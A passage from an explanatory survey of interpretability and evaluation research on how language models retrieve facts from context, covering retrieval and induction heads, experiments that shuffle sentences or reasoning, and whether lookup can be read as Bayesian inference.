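They then disabled these heads and tested the models on new hidden sentences. With about 50 retrieval heads disabled, every model scored below 50, while disabling random heads had much less effect. Models with some of the heads disabled might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more disabled, they gave fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach.

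The effect also appeared in more realistic tests. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered one model's scores by 9.2% and 23.1%, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Neither intervention made much difference when the model answered exam questions directly from stored knowledge. But disabling retrieval heads hurt its performance when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it then had to refer back to the question and its earlier steps.

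Wu and colleagues took their results as strong evidence that precise retrieval needs full attention, because they knew of no model with a fixed-size state that passed the needle test. Lindqvist and Orvieto have since weakened that argument. After training with repeated sentences and reweighting throughout, one of their linear models retrieved 54% of the needles in contexts of up to 8,192 tokens, and 84% when the prompt repeated the words just before the needle.

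The original score also misses heads that find relevant text without copying it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much attention a head directs from the words of a question to the passages that contain the answer. They needed only 70 examples from a realistic test with long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the 32 heads with the highest new scores made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the top 32 by the original score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test itself. Only eight heads were in both groups. This suggests that locating the right passage and copying words from it are partly separate jobs. (It also means that a count of retrieval heads depends heavily on how we define them.)

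Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model. They generated responses from the normal model and from a copy with its retrieval heads disabled, then trained the model to prefer the normal model's responses. On a set of tests with 128,000-token contexts, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 46.40 to 48.68. The score for citing sources rose by 70%, though only from 3.09 to 5.25, and the score for ranking passages by relevance rose by 32%.

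Part of the gain did not depend on retrieval heads, since the average still rose to 47.19 when Ma and Okazaki disabled the same number of other heads instead. For Qwen3-8B, whose retrieval scores are less concentrated in a few heads, the improvement at this length was only 0.89 points, and disabling random heads worked slightly better.

### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

If retrieval explains few-shot learning, disabling induction heads should make it much worse. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with the heads that carry task vectors in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

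They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the head's average attention to the correct earlier token when a random sequence of 50 tokens appears twice. For the task-vector score, they recorded the head's average activation on normal few-shot prompts for a task, such as translation. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed the task, and inserted the recorded activation. The score is the resulting improvement in the model's prediction of the correct answer.

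Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both induction and task-vector scores. Seven of the 12 models had no such heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top task-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on task-vector scores. Disabling the top induction heads could therefore also disable some useful task-vector heads.

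To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the 1 to 20% of heads that scored highest for one type, but spared any in the top 2% for the other. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average. They tested this on 19 tasks they hadn't used for scoring, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads did. Disabling task-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two types was larger in bigger models. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

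The results were different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads had a larger effect on this measure, although the gap narrowed as models got bigger. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The worked examples in these prompts never included the answer to the final case, so looking up an earlier pair couldn't help, as in the translation prompt that ends with "window:". Four of the 19 tasks tested links between entities and their attributes, as in the passage about Ann, but the main result averages over all 19. It shows that task-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks in general, without showing which heads matter more for questions about a passage.

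The two types of head may still be related in how they develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and task-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the task-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that simple copying helps a network learn the more complex mechanism.

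Training a model to copy doesn't necessarily speed this up. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy, into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion weights. Each model received the same amount of computation as one trained only on natural text. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance didn't reliably improve. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text was clearly the best on simple few-shot tasks.

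Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of the largest models and measured the change in few-shot accuracy:

| Training text | Induction heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The model trained on natural text relied most on its induction heads. Extra training on copying seems to have distributed the computation over more heads, so each mattered less. Sabry and Belz conclude that finding heads with the characteristic copying pattern doesn't show that a model's performance depends on them. The figures are rather noisy, since disabling random heads in the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%.

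The losses in the first column don't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz didn't spare the heads that also carry task vectors. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar loss before they corrected for this overlap.

Lindqvist and Orvieto did find that repetition in training helped their linear models, but they repeated natural sentences instead of random tokens and tested whether the models could find facts in a document. More practice at copying can thus improve retrieval without making a model better at learning a task from examples.

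## What permuting the sentences of a passage does to question answering

The six sentences of the passage about Ann can be put in 720 orders, and a careful reader would answer "Lima" after each one. A language model could do the same by several very different methods, so that result alone would not show which one it used.

### Three predictions

The sentences in a passage might be exchangeable evidence about a task, like the word pairs in the translation prompt. If so, the posterior over tasks depends only on which sentences the passage contains, and shuffling them does not change it. We can call this the exchangeable account.

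Alternatively, the task variable might set the probability of moving from one hidden state to the next, as in the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. A shuffled passage would then contain many improbable transitions under every task, so we would expect shuffling to make the answers worse.

Permuting the sentences of a passage makes it less probable, but this alone does not change the posterior over tasks, which depends only on how probable the passage is under each task relative to the others, and on the prior. Suppose a passage has six sentences, with five joins between them, and every kind of biography gives a natural join a probability of 0.5 and a broken join 0.02. Breaking all five joins makes the passage about ten million times less likely under each kind, so the factor cancels and the posterior stays the same.

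The posterior does change if another task gives broken joins a higher probability. Suppose a list of unconnected notes gives every join a probability of 0.1. The intact passage then favours a biography over notes by a factor of 5⁵, or 3,125, and the shuffled passage favours notes by the same factor. A model that treats a biography as a list of notes can no longer infer, for example, that the last city mentioned is the person's current home. Shuffled passages are also rare in training, so training does little to determine how a network handles them.

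On the lookup account, the model searches the passage for the sentence about Ann and takes the city from it. Shuffling moves this sentence but doesn't change it, so the answer stays the same unless the sentence needs its neighbours to show who it is about, as "She lives in Lima" would.

All three accounts predict much the same for this passage because its sentences have no natural order. Shuffling a story would test the unfolding account. But shuffling cannot distinguish the exchangeable account from lookup if each sentence makes sense alone, because both then predict no change.

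### Swapping two cities

We can separate them by swapping Ann's and Tom's cities, so that Tom lives in Lima and Ann in Oslo. The words, their counts, the topic and the format stay the same, but the right answer changes.

A model that keeps only a summary of the words or the topic has to make the same forecast for both versions. If the two are equally likely, its log loss is at least 1 bit on average. If someone deals out all six cities at random, the loss is at least log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and the model is right one time in six. A model that looks up Ann's sentence can be right every time. (A task variable that listed everybody's city would also pass, but it would gain a coordinate with each new person.)

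The shuffle is still needed alongside the swap, because a model that always gave the city in the fourth sentence would pass the swap and usually fail the shuffle.

| How the model answers | Sentences shuffled | Two cities swapped |
|---|---|---|
| From a short summary that ignores order | Same forecast | Same forecast, so right at most half the time |
| From expectations about how texts unfold | Worse if the sentences had a natural order | Depends on what it remembers |
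| With the city in the fourth sentence | Usually wrong | Right |
| With the city in the sentence about Ann | Right | Right |

Lindqvist and Orvieto ran a similar test in which they replaced the answers in documents. A new word changes the word counts, however, so a summary based on those counts could reflect the replacement. Swapping sentences avoids this problem because it leaves the counts the same.

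Shuffling the words of a passage is a cruder way to break the links between people and cities. Word counts stay the same, but lookup fails because nothing connects Ann to Lima any more. Comparing shuffled sentences with shuffled words therefore gives some of the same information as a swap.

### BERT on shuffled passages

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tested BERT, an early transformer that reads a text in both directions. They trained a version with 110 million weights separately on each of five datasets of questions about passages. The model had to select a stretch of the passage as its answer or label the question unanswerable. They then shuffled the sentences within each passage, but only in the test data.

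The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one. The last column shows the score when the model received the intact passage but no question.

| Collection | Average passage (words) | Intact | Shuffled | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 49.5 |
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 32.7 |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 20.2 |
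| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 13.4 |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 |

Sen and Saffari point out that the model kept over 93% of its score on SQuAD and QuAC after shuffling. This slightly overstates its robustness, because part of the score doesn't depend on finding the answer in the passage. On SQuAD, for example, a model earns credit for declining to answer unanswerable questions, and shuffling hardly affects those. A rough correction is to divide the points lost to shuffling by the points the question adds. On SQuAD, the question adds 26.1 points and shuffling removes 5.1 of them, or about a fifth. The share is similar for Natural Questions and NewsQA, but 71% for TriviaQA.

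The two largest drops are on the collections with the longest passages, but truncation is unlikely to explain them. If BERT had been given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, shuffling would often have moved the answer past the cutoff. Sen and Saffari don't discuss this, but they used BERT's standard procedure, which divides a long passage into overlapping windows of up to 384 tokens, with a new window starting every 128 tokens, so the answer is always in some window.

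The windows could still cause part of the loss, because shuffling a long passage often puts neighbouring sentences into different windows, which BERT reads separately. In a passage of 746 words, or very roughly 970 tokens, two sentences that used to be neighbours end up about 320 tokens apart on average. A SQuAD passage usually fits into one window, where BERT can still connect the sentences. The large drops may therefore show that BERT needed two sentences together, rather than in the right order. Length can't be the whole explanation, since QuAC has fairly long passages and its score barely fell, although it had little room to fall.

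These results fit lookup better than the unfolding account, at least for the short passages. Sen and Saffari also found that more of their models answered a question correctly when more of its words appeared in the passage, as we would expect if BERT finds answers by matching.

But answering a question from the passage doesn't always require finding the right sentence. A rule that answered "who" with the first person named, "when" with the first date and "where" with the first place scored 30.0 on SQuAD and 35.9 on Natural Questions. For the passage about Ann, this rule would answer "Oslo".

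A count of the words can also do part of the job. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, trained BERT on passages with all their words shuffled and tested it on intact ones. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of English exam questions, where guessing would give 25%:

| Training passages | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
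| None | 48.1 | 51.5 |
| Words shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 |
| Intact | 75.6 | 64.7 |

On the middle-school questions, including the passage with its words shuffled raised the score by 15 points, and restoring their order raised it by another 12. Some of the questions evidently needed only the passage's vocabulary, which supports a summary that ignores order. Scores were high even without any passage in training, which shows how many clues the questions and answer options contained. A swap would be a better test here than either kind of shuffling, because it leaves no such clues.

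### Position in long contexts

Large language models read contexts hundreds of times longer than BERT's windows, and for them a sentence's position can matter even if the sentences around it don't. The best-known example is the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook information halfway through a long context. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) cites this work by Liu and colleagues and reports a similar pattern, with better answers when the relevant documents came last. The exchangeable account rules out any such effect. Lookup can account for it only by also assuming that the search works better in some places than in others.

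A sentence's position doesn't always have a notable effect on accuracy. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the search software company Chroma, tested 18 models on finding one sentence in a long text. Their accuracy fell as the text got longer but did not vary notably across the 11 positions where the sentence was placed. Position may matter less when the sentence closely matches the question and is therefore easy to recognise.

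Chroma also tested models on coherent essays and on the same essays with all their sentences shuffled. According to hamel.dev's *P6*, notes on a talk about the report, models did slightly better with the shuffled text, even though we might expect a foreign sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. This is evidence against the unfolding account, under which shuffling should hurt or at best make no difference. Plain lookup comes closer because it predicts no change, but it doesn't explain the improvement either.

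Search systems normally rank the texts they give a model by apparent relevance. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) put Wikipedia articles into contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and compared the ranked order with the average of three random orders. Models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1M families did better with the ranked order, and their advantage increased with context length. For other models the effect depended on the search method, and some did worse. The articles were the same in every order, so these models didn't treat them as exchangeable. The models also didn't share a simple preference for one end of the context that we could add to the lookup account.

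Chlon and colleagues permuted evidence whose order should clearly not matter. They gave two models 3,059 claims or questions, each with two possible verdicts and 3 to 60 pieces of evidence. They divided each list of evidence into six consecutive bands and shuffled only within the bands, so even in a list of 60, no piece moved more than nine places.

Averaging the forecasts over the orders lowered the log loss by 0.104 nats for one model and 0.0098 for the other. Averaging can't raise the expected loss, so only the size of the reduction is informative. A model would get a reduction of 0.104 nats if it gave the right verdict a probability of 0.34 after half of the orders and 0.86 after the other half. For a reduction of 0.0098, the two probabilities could be about 0.52 and 0.68. So one of the models was far from treating the evidence as exchangeable, even though the pieces moved only short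 distances.

Hints about a hidden answer are even closer to exchangeable evidence. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) built passages from independent hints and scored each hint by how far it narrows down the answer. Fairly small language models generally answered more questions correctly when the hints ran from the highest score to the lowest than in the reverse order. A Bayesian who treated the hints as independent evidence would reach the same posterior in either order. Lookup doesn't predict a difference either, though no single hint contains an answer to look up. The models may give early evidence more weight, or a strong first hint may help them interpret the rest.

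### Shuffled reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text then becomes part of the context. It seems like the kind of text where order should matter most. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of such reasoning and had the model that wrote it give an answer immediately, without further thought. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after shuffling:

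| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 58.1 → 55.6 | 55.9 → 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 90.9 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

Chen and colleagues' summary, a loss of less than half a percentage point, is right for mathematics but not for programming, where the loss was 2 to 10 points. A program is a sequence of lines, so shuffling probably scrambled drafts that the model could otherwise have copied.

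In mathematics, the reasoning usually states the answer, often several times, so a model can simply look it up. With GPT-OSS, the lines could be in random order and the original question missing, and accuracy was still 91.3%. Without the reasoning it was 4%. To see what else the model used, Chen and colleagues masked parts of the text:

| Masked in the reasoning | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
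|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| The answer | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| The answer and all letters | 68.1 | 51.8 |

Masking every occurrence of the answer lowered the score by 18 points, which confirms that lookup was important. But the model often answered correctly without it. In one problem, the reasoning contains the numbers 21 and 49 as well as their sum, so a reader can still add them when the 70 is masked.

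Shuffling hardly mattered as long as either the answer or the words remained. When both were removed, shuffling lowered the score by 16 points. One explanation is that words such as "divisors" or "the required sum" label the numbers, so the model can find the right ones wherever they appear. Without labels, a number's position is one of the few clues to its role. If so, shuffling sentences does little harm because they contain their own labels, as "Ann lives in Lima" contains Ann's name.

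The lookup involved more than choosing the most frequent candidate. Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence giving 123 as the answer, repeating it three times as often as the true answer occurred. Accuracy didn't change when the lines were in order but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% when they were shuffled, so order may help a model a little in telling a real conclusion from a false one.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, ran similar tests on multiple-choice questions with models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. On 1,500 questions in one set-up, accuracy depended on the reasoning in the context as follows:

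| Reasoning in the context | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 |
| Intact | 84.2 |

Once again, shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, which counts against the unfolding account. But the shuffled words alone provided 57% of the benefit of the intact reasoning, which lookup can't easily explain. Knowing which words occurred helps a lot when the task is to choose among given options.

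Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic barely improved accuracy, so a summary of the topic wouldn't be enough. Removing every line that explicitly stated the answer made little difference.

Shuffling does more harm to facts like Ann's address. If we cut that passage into blocks of three words, "Ann lives in" is one block and "Lima" begins the next, so shuffling the blocks would destroy the answer. Wang and Wei's results therefore apply to reasoning that supports an option in many places, and we shouldn't expect the same for a fact that appears once.

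Wang and Wei also made a change similar to the city swap. In the reasoning, they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy fell, but the models chose that wrong option only about 6 to 8% of the time. A model that looked up the answer by its wording should have chosen it far more often. The comparison with Ann isn't exact, because the rest of the reasoning still supported the original option, while nothing else in Ann's passage indicates where she lives.

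### Sentences that depend on other sentences

Lookup predicts that shuffling hurts performance when the relevant sentence can't be understood on its own. Suppose a passage says where each of four women lives, in the form "Ann is a nurse. She lives in Lima." If we shuffle the eight sentences and the model takes each "she" to be the last woman named, it will attach the sentence about Lima to Ann only one time in five. The exchangeable account still predicts no harm, so passages with pronouns could distinguish it from lookup. They would be less useful for distinguishing lookup from the unfolding account, since both predict harm.

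*eTracer* (2026) describes a system that checks which sentences of a source support or contradict a statement, a task where neighbouring sentences matter. One version considers the surrounding text and another takes each sentence by itself. When the source's sentences were shuffled, the F1 score for contradictions of the version that uses context fell by 21.1% in relative terms. On three broader scores, that version fell to within two points of the one that takes each sentence by itself. Shuffling thus removed roughly what the neighbouring sentences had contributed and left the rest of the performance intact, as one would expect from lookup.

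Other questions require combining several sentences, even if each is clear on its own. An example is "Ann's brother is Joe. Joe lives in Delhi. Where does Ann's brother live?" In this order, a model with a causal mask can encode that Joe is Ann's brother before it reaches "Delhi", and can then link the city to Ann immediately. If the first two sentences are swapped, the model processes "Delhi" before anything has linked Joe to Ann, so it has to make the connection later, for example by looking up the brother and then his city.

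Huang and colleagues tested the effect of order on 2,417 questions that need two to four documents each, mixed with irrelevant ones to make up to 20. They arranged the needed documents in the order of the reasoning or in reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of their models:

| Model | Reverse order | Original mixed order | Reasoning order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.8 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
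| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 36.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 55.7 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the task | 61.4 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained, two-way attention | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 44.9 | 47.3 | 49.5 |

Without extra training, the models with a causal mask showed no consistent preference for any document order. After training on such questions, they all did best when the documents followed the reasoning order, even though the documents in the training examples came in no particular order. The models seem to have learned a method that works more easily in one direction. Allowing attention in both directions within the context improved accuracy and mostly reduced the effect of order. This fits the idea that the causal mask causes the effect, but it can't be the only cause, because Flan-T5 reads its context in both directions and still had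 a clear preference.

The differences are only a few points, so even completely reversing the order leaves most answers unchanged, as we would expect if the models can usually do the lookups in either order. Models without extra training also generally did worse when irrelevant documents separated the needed ones.

Two further results from the same experiments support the lookup explanation. The models put more attention on at least one document when they answered correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore ran Qwen2.5-7B on several orders of the same documents and kept the answer with the highest peak attention, which raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. When they removed the document for the first step, accuracy fell but stayed fairly high, so some of these questions need fewer lookups than intended.

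Order can matter more in logical deduction. Huang and colleagues cite *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) as finding that models are sensitive to the order of the premises, even though the order makes no logical difference. This is evidence against treating the premises as exchangeable. It is compatible with a chain of lookups, each depending on the one before, and with the unfolding account, since written proofs usually state premises in the order they are used.

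A model could avoid all such effects if it first sorted the sentences into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with a causal mask can't restore a shuffled sequence to its original order, even when it is given a description of the shuffle and however many layers it has. Undoing any shuffle requires moving at least one item to an earlier position, and the mask prevents information from moving to earlier positions.

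Removing the mask makes the task possible with two layers. So does adding meaningless tokens at the end, because these can collect information from the whole sequence. Alur and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason writing out intermediate steps helps language models. Their network has only attention layers, so the proof doesn't directly cover real models. The proof also doesn't apply to a single lookup like the question about Ann, which comes last and can draw on all six sentences without sorting them.

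### How much of the order models use and keep

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures how much a model relies on the order of earlier sentences when it predicts ordinary text rather than answering questions. Llama-3.1-8B predicted 30 tokens from the middle of a document, given up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text. That text was intact, had its sentences shuffled or reversed, or had all its tokens shuffled. Comparing intact text with shuffled sentences isolates the benefit of sentence order, while comparing shuffled sentences with shuffled tokens isolates the benefit of keeping sentences whole.

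Sentence order and sentence content both contribute less at greater distances, but the contribution of order falls faster. Per token, it fell roughly as distance^−1.26 and approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. The contribution of content fell as distance^−0.78 and continued much further back. A tenfold increase in distance therefore divides the contribution of order by about 18 and that of content by about 6.

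This suggests that the unfolding account describes nearby text, since the next sentence depends on what has just happened. In distant text, it matters which sentences appear, but their order hardly matters, as both the exchangeable account and lookup predict. If the same holds for questions about a passage, shuffling should do little harm unless it separates sentences that belong together. But Barenholtz measured the prediction of running text, where no question singles out one sentence.

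Shuffling also replaces the sentences just before the target with others from further back, so broken transitions may not cause all of the loss. Reversing the sentences keeps neighbouring sentences together but also changes which ones come last. The effect of reversal was also concentrated at short range, which suggests that recency accounts for at least some of the loss.

Barenholtz then removed one earlier sentence at a time. Removing a sentence made the prediction worse about 90% of the time for the nearest sentences and 55 to 60% of the time for those more than 500 tokens back. Random variation would give about 50% if distant sentences had no influence, so each distant sentence contributes very little on average. Many small contributions look more like evidence about something shared, such as a topic or style, than like one lookup. In fiction, the first one or two sentences mattered slightly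 more than their distance would suggest, perhaps because they introduce characters that later sentences mention.

Models may make little use of distant order because they lose track of it or because they don't need it. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, a detective novel of about 93,000 tokens. They then showed the models two 50-word passages and asked which had come first. Accuracy was near chance for passages close together and reached at least 70% for those far apart. People who had recently read the book showed the same pattern.

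A reader could work out the order of passages from the plot, so the researchers also cut the novel into blocks of four sentences, shuffled them, and asked for the order in the shuffled text, where the plot no longer helped. Neither model did significantly worse. Pink and colleagues traced the ability to a signal that changes steadily through the text, and to a single attention head that recovers this signal when a passage reappears in the question. The head looks up the passage by its content and retrieves its position.

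An order-free summary couldn't answer such questions, so these models keep more information than the exchangeable account requires. They may also detect that a text is out of order. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-27B was prompted to consider coherence, its activations moved further from those for human text as more sentences were shuffled, even though word counts stayed the same. A model that answers correctly after shuffling may therefore still have kept the order, even if the answer didn't depend on it, as with the question about Ann.

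## Whether retrieval is itself Bayesian inference over a larger variable

If we choose a large enough task variable, Bayes' rule requires the model to copy the city from the sentence about Ann, even though finding that sentence and copying from it does not seem to need a posterior.

### The table of facts

The argument has three premises:

1. The task variable θ is a table that lists a home city for everyone the passage might mention, and each passage has its own table.
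2. Every sentence correctly reports one entry of the table.
3. The right answer to a question about a person is that person's entry.

Suppose the table covers seven people, the six in the passage and a seventh called Zoe. Each is equally likely to live in any of 256 cities, wherever the others live. There are 256⁷ such tables, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. The sentence "Ann lives in Lima" rules out every table that puts Ann elsewhere, leaving 256⁶ tables. After all six sentences, 256 tables remain, all with Ann in Lima. The posterior predictive therefore gives "Lima" a probability of 1, and lookup gives the same answer.

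The remaining tables are identical except that each lists a different city for Zoe, so the forecast for any one city is 1/256. There is no sentence about Zoe for lookup to find. But softmax weights always sum to 1, so an attention head looking up Zoe would still return something, perhaps the city of the person with the most similar name.

A different prior can change the forecast for Zoe without changing the answer for Ann. Suppose people in the same passage tend to live in the same place, so that the next person lives in a given city with probability (k + 1/256)/(n + 1), where k of the n people so far live there. If all six people lived in Lima, the forecast would put Zoe there too with probability 86%. (If texts usually answer such questions with "the passage doesn't say", premise 3 is wrong, and the best forecast favours that reply.)

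In *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023), Huang, Zelikman and colleagues trained transformers with a new random vector for each character in every training sequence, so the network read each text as if it were in a new substitution cipher. For each text, the network had to infer the key, a table with 128 entries, one for each character. The ideal forecast averages over all possible keys, weighted by their posterior probabilities. By the end of 512-character sequences, a probe could recover the key from the network's activations with an average precision of 99.6%.

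Lookup is the special case of inferring a table in which one sentence is enough for each entry. "Ann lives in Lima", for example, determines Ann's entry on its own. By contrast, in a text where "z" stood for "b", no single phrase identified the letter. After someone was "carrying a zat", the probe's output narrowed to b, h, c or m. It narrowed to b alone only near the end, after phrases such as "flew zackward".

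The same training improved plain lookup. On prompts such as "A->2 C->4 G->5 C->", where the answer is 4, accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 48.5% for an ordinary character-level model. This suggests the two skills overlap, although the ordinary model was also at a disadvantage because random symbols are unlike its training text.

### When copying pays

Copying is clearly right for the question about Ann, so agreement with Bayes' rule there proves little. Elsewhere, copying can be a mistake. Suppose half of all sources always put the same symbol after a given symbol, and the other half choose every symbol at random from 64. The symbol *a* has appeared once, followed by *b*, and has just appeared again. If we ignore the evidence from other symbols, the probability of another *b* is 0.5 + 0.5/64, or 51%. If *b* does follow, the odds that the source is repetitive rise to 64 to 1, and copying is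 over 98% likely to be right the next time *a* appears. If another symbol follows, the source must be random, and the probability of *b* falls to 1/64.

Feder and Urbanke tested whether transformers copy when copying would improve their predictions. They used the shared-base source described earlier, where each symbol's list of probabilities for the next symbol is a distorted version of the same base frequencies. The number of distortions, from 0 to 8, is fixed within a sequence and unknown to the forecaster. With no distortions, all the lists are identical, so a symbol's last successor predicts its next one no better than any other past symbol does. More distortions concentrate each list on fewer symbols, so a symbol is more likely to be followed by the same successor again.

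They trained two four-layer transformers with the same starting weights on the same 6.4 million sequences. The first network received each sequence with its tokens in the original order. For the second, they shuffled everything after the first token of each sequence, which preserves the symbol counts but destroys the link between a symbol and its successor, so this network could learn frequencies but not copying. They then tested both networks on ordered sequences and took the difference in loss as the transformer's gain from order.

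The Bayesian counterpart is the difference in loss between a forecaster that uses order and one that uses only frequencies. Both know the source family and its prior, so this prediction doesn't depend on the transformers' results. The table gives the gains for the next token, with two training runs where available:

| Distortions | Tokens seen | Bayesian gain (bits) | Transformer gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
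| 0 | 16 | −0.064 | −0.085, −0.086 |
| 0 | 32 | −0.031 | −0.067, −0.061 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.060 | 0.054, 0.060 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.062 | 0.055, 0.057 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.079 | 0.084, 0.085 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.183 | 0.184, 0.181 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.262 | 0.263 |

With no distortions, even the ideal forecaster predicts worse when it uses order. It starts out uncertain whether copying helps in this sequence, so it copies a little until the evidence counts against copying. The transformer makes the same kind of mistake, but after 32 tokens its loss from using order is about twice as large. With two or three distortions, the transformer's gain from using order matches the ideal forecaster's to within 0.007 bits.

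This is the strongest evidence that copying can be part of Bayesian inference, because the source family determines in advance when copying should improve prediction and by how much. Feder and Urbanke caution that equal losses don't establish that the network computes a posterior. The test also uses a fixed-size table of 64 × 64 probabilities. A sequence of 64 tokens is very short relative to that table, and in short contexts inference about a fixed-dimensional variable can be indistinguishable from lookup. So we can't infer from this result how well the account works for a table that grows.

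### What the table leaves unexplained

For a passage about people, the table does grow, since every new person adds an entry. It is then hardly shorter than the context, as with the earlier list of 1,000 home cities, because a model can discard only the wording and the order. A task variable was useful earlier because it specified what a network could forget and which small summary to look for in its activations, but the table specifies neither.

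Most of the explanation also comes from the lookup mechanism. The posterior gives the right answer, "Lima", but does not show how a network finds it among a hundred thousand tokens. Nor does it explain why models with disabled retrieval heads mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. To explain such errors, we need to know what the heads match and what they copy.

Every forecaster is also Bayesian for some prior. We can treat each complete text as a separate task, as with the eight sequences of three flips, and use the forecaster's own probability for that text as that task's prior probability. Even a model that answered "Perth" whatever the passage said about Ann would count as Bayesian. Calling a model Bayesian is therefore informative only if we choose the prior independently of the behaviour we want to explain, as Feder and Urbanke did.

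### Conflicting statements

With an independent prior, the Bayesian account makes predictions that lookup alone does not, as in the copying test and the forecast for Zoe. The same is true when a passage states that Ann lives in Lima and later that she lives in Cairo, because lookup finds both sentences but provides no rule for choosing between them.

Premise 2 rules out such a passage, so we have to relax it. Suppose each sentence is right with probability 0.9 and otherwise names one of the other 255 cities at random. If one sentence says Lima and another says Cairo, each city has a probability of 47%, and there is a 5% chance that both sentences are wrong. A second, independent sentence for Lima raises its probability above 99.9%. But if the sentences are reliable and people sometimes move, the latest sentence gives the current city, however often the passage gave the earlier one.

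*Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory layer that stores associations in a matrix of fixed size and updates it by Bayes' rule. One noise term accounts for inaccurate observations, and another for changes in what the memory represents. Suppose the layer started with little prior information, has seen the value 10 for a key, and now sees 20 for the same key, and observations have a noise variance of 1. If the true value can't change, the new estimate is about 15. If it can change between observations with a variance of 8, the new estimate is about 19.

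All keys share the matrix, so storing one fact can disturb another. In a two-key example from Dowling and colleagues, the keys have a dot product of 0.77. With DeltaNet's update rule, a new value for one key shifts the output for the other by 77% as much. The Bayesian layer also tracks how certain each part of the memory is. After repeated evidence about the second key, its output shifts by only 25% as much.

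They show that DeltaNet's rule follows from the Bayesian one if the layer discards these differences in certainty before each update. Keeping them improved recall when sequences were longer, or keys overlapped more, than in training. Bayes' rule can therefore help in designing a lookup mechanism, although the earlier limit on how many facts a memory of fixed size can hold still applies.

### Attention weights as posterior probabilities

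Instead of inferring the table, we can treat the context as given and infer which stored item a query refers to. Suppose all keys have the same length, each is equally likely, and the query is one of them plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s² in each coordinate. The posterior probability of a key is then proportional to exp(key · query / s²), so the posterior probabilities are softmax attention weights with dot-product scores divided by s².

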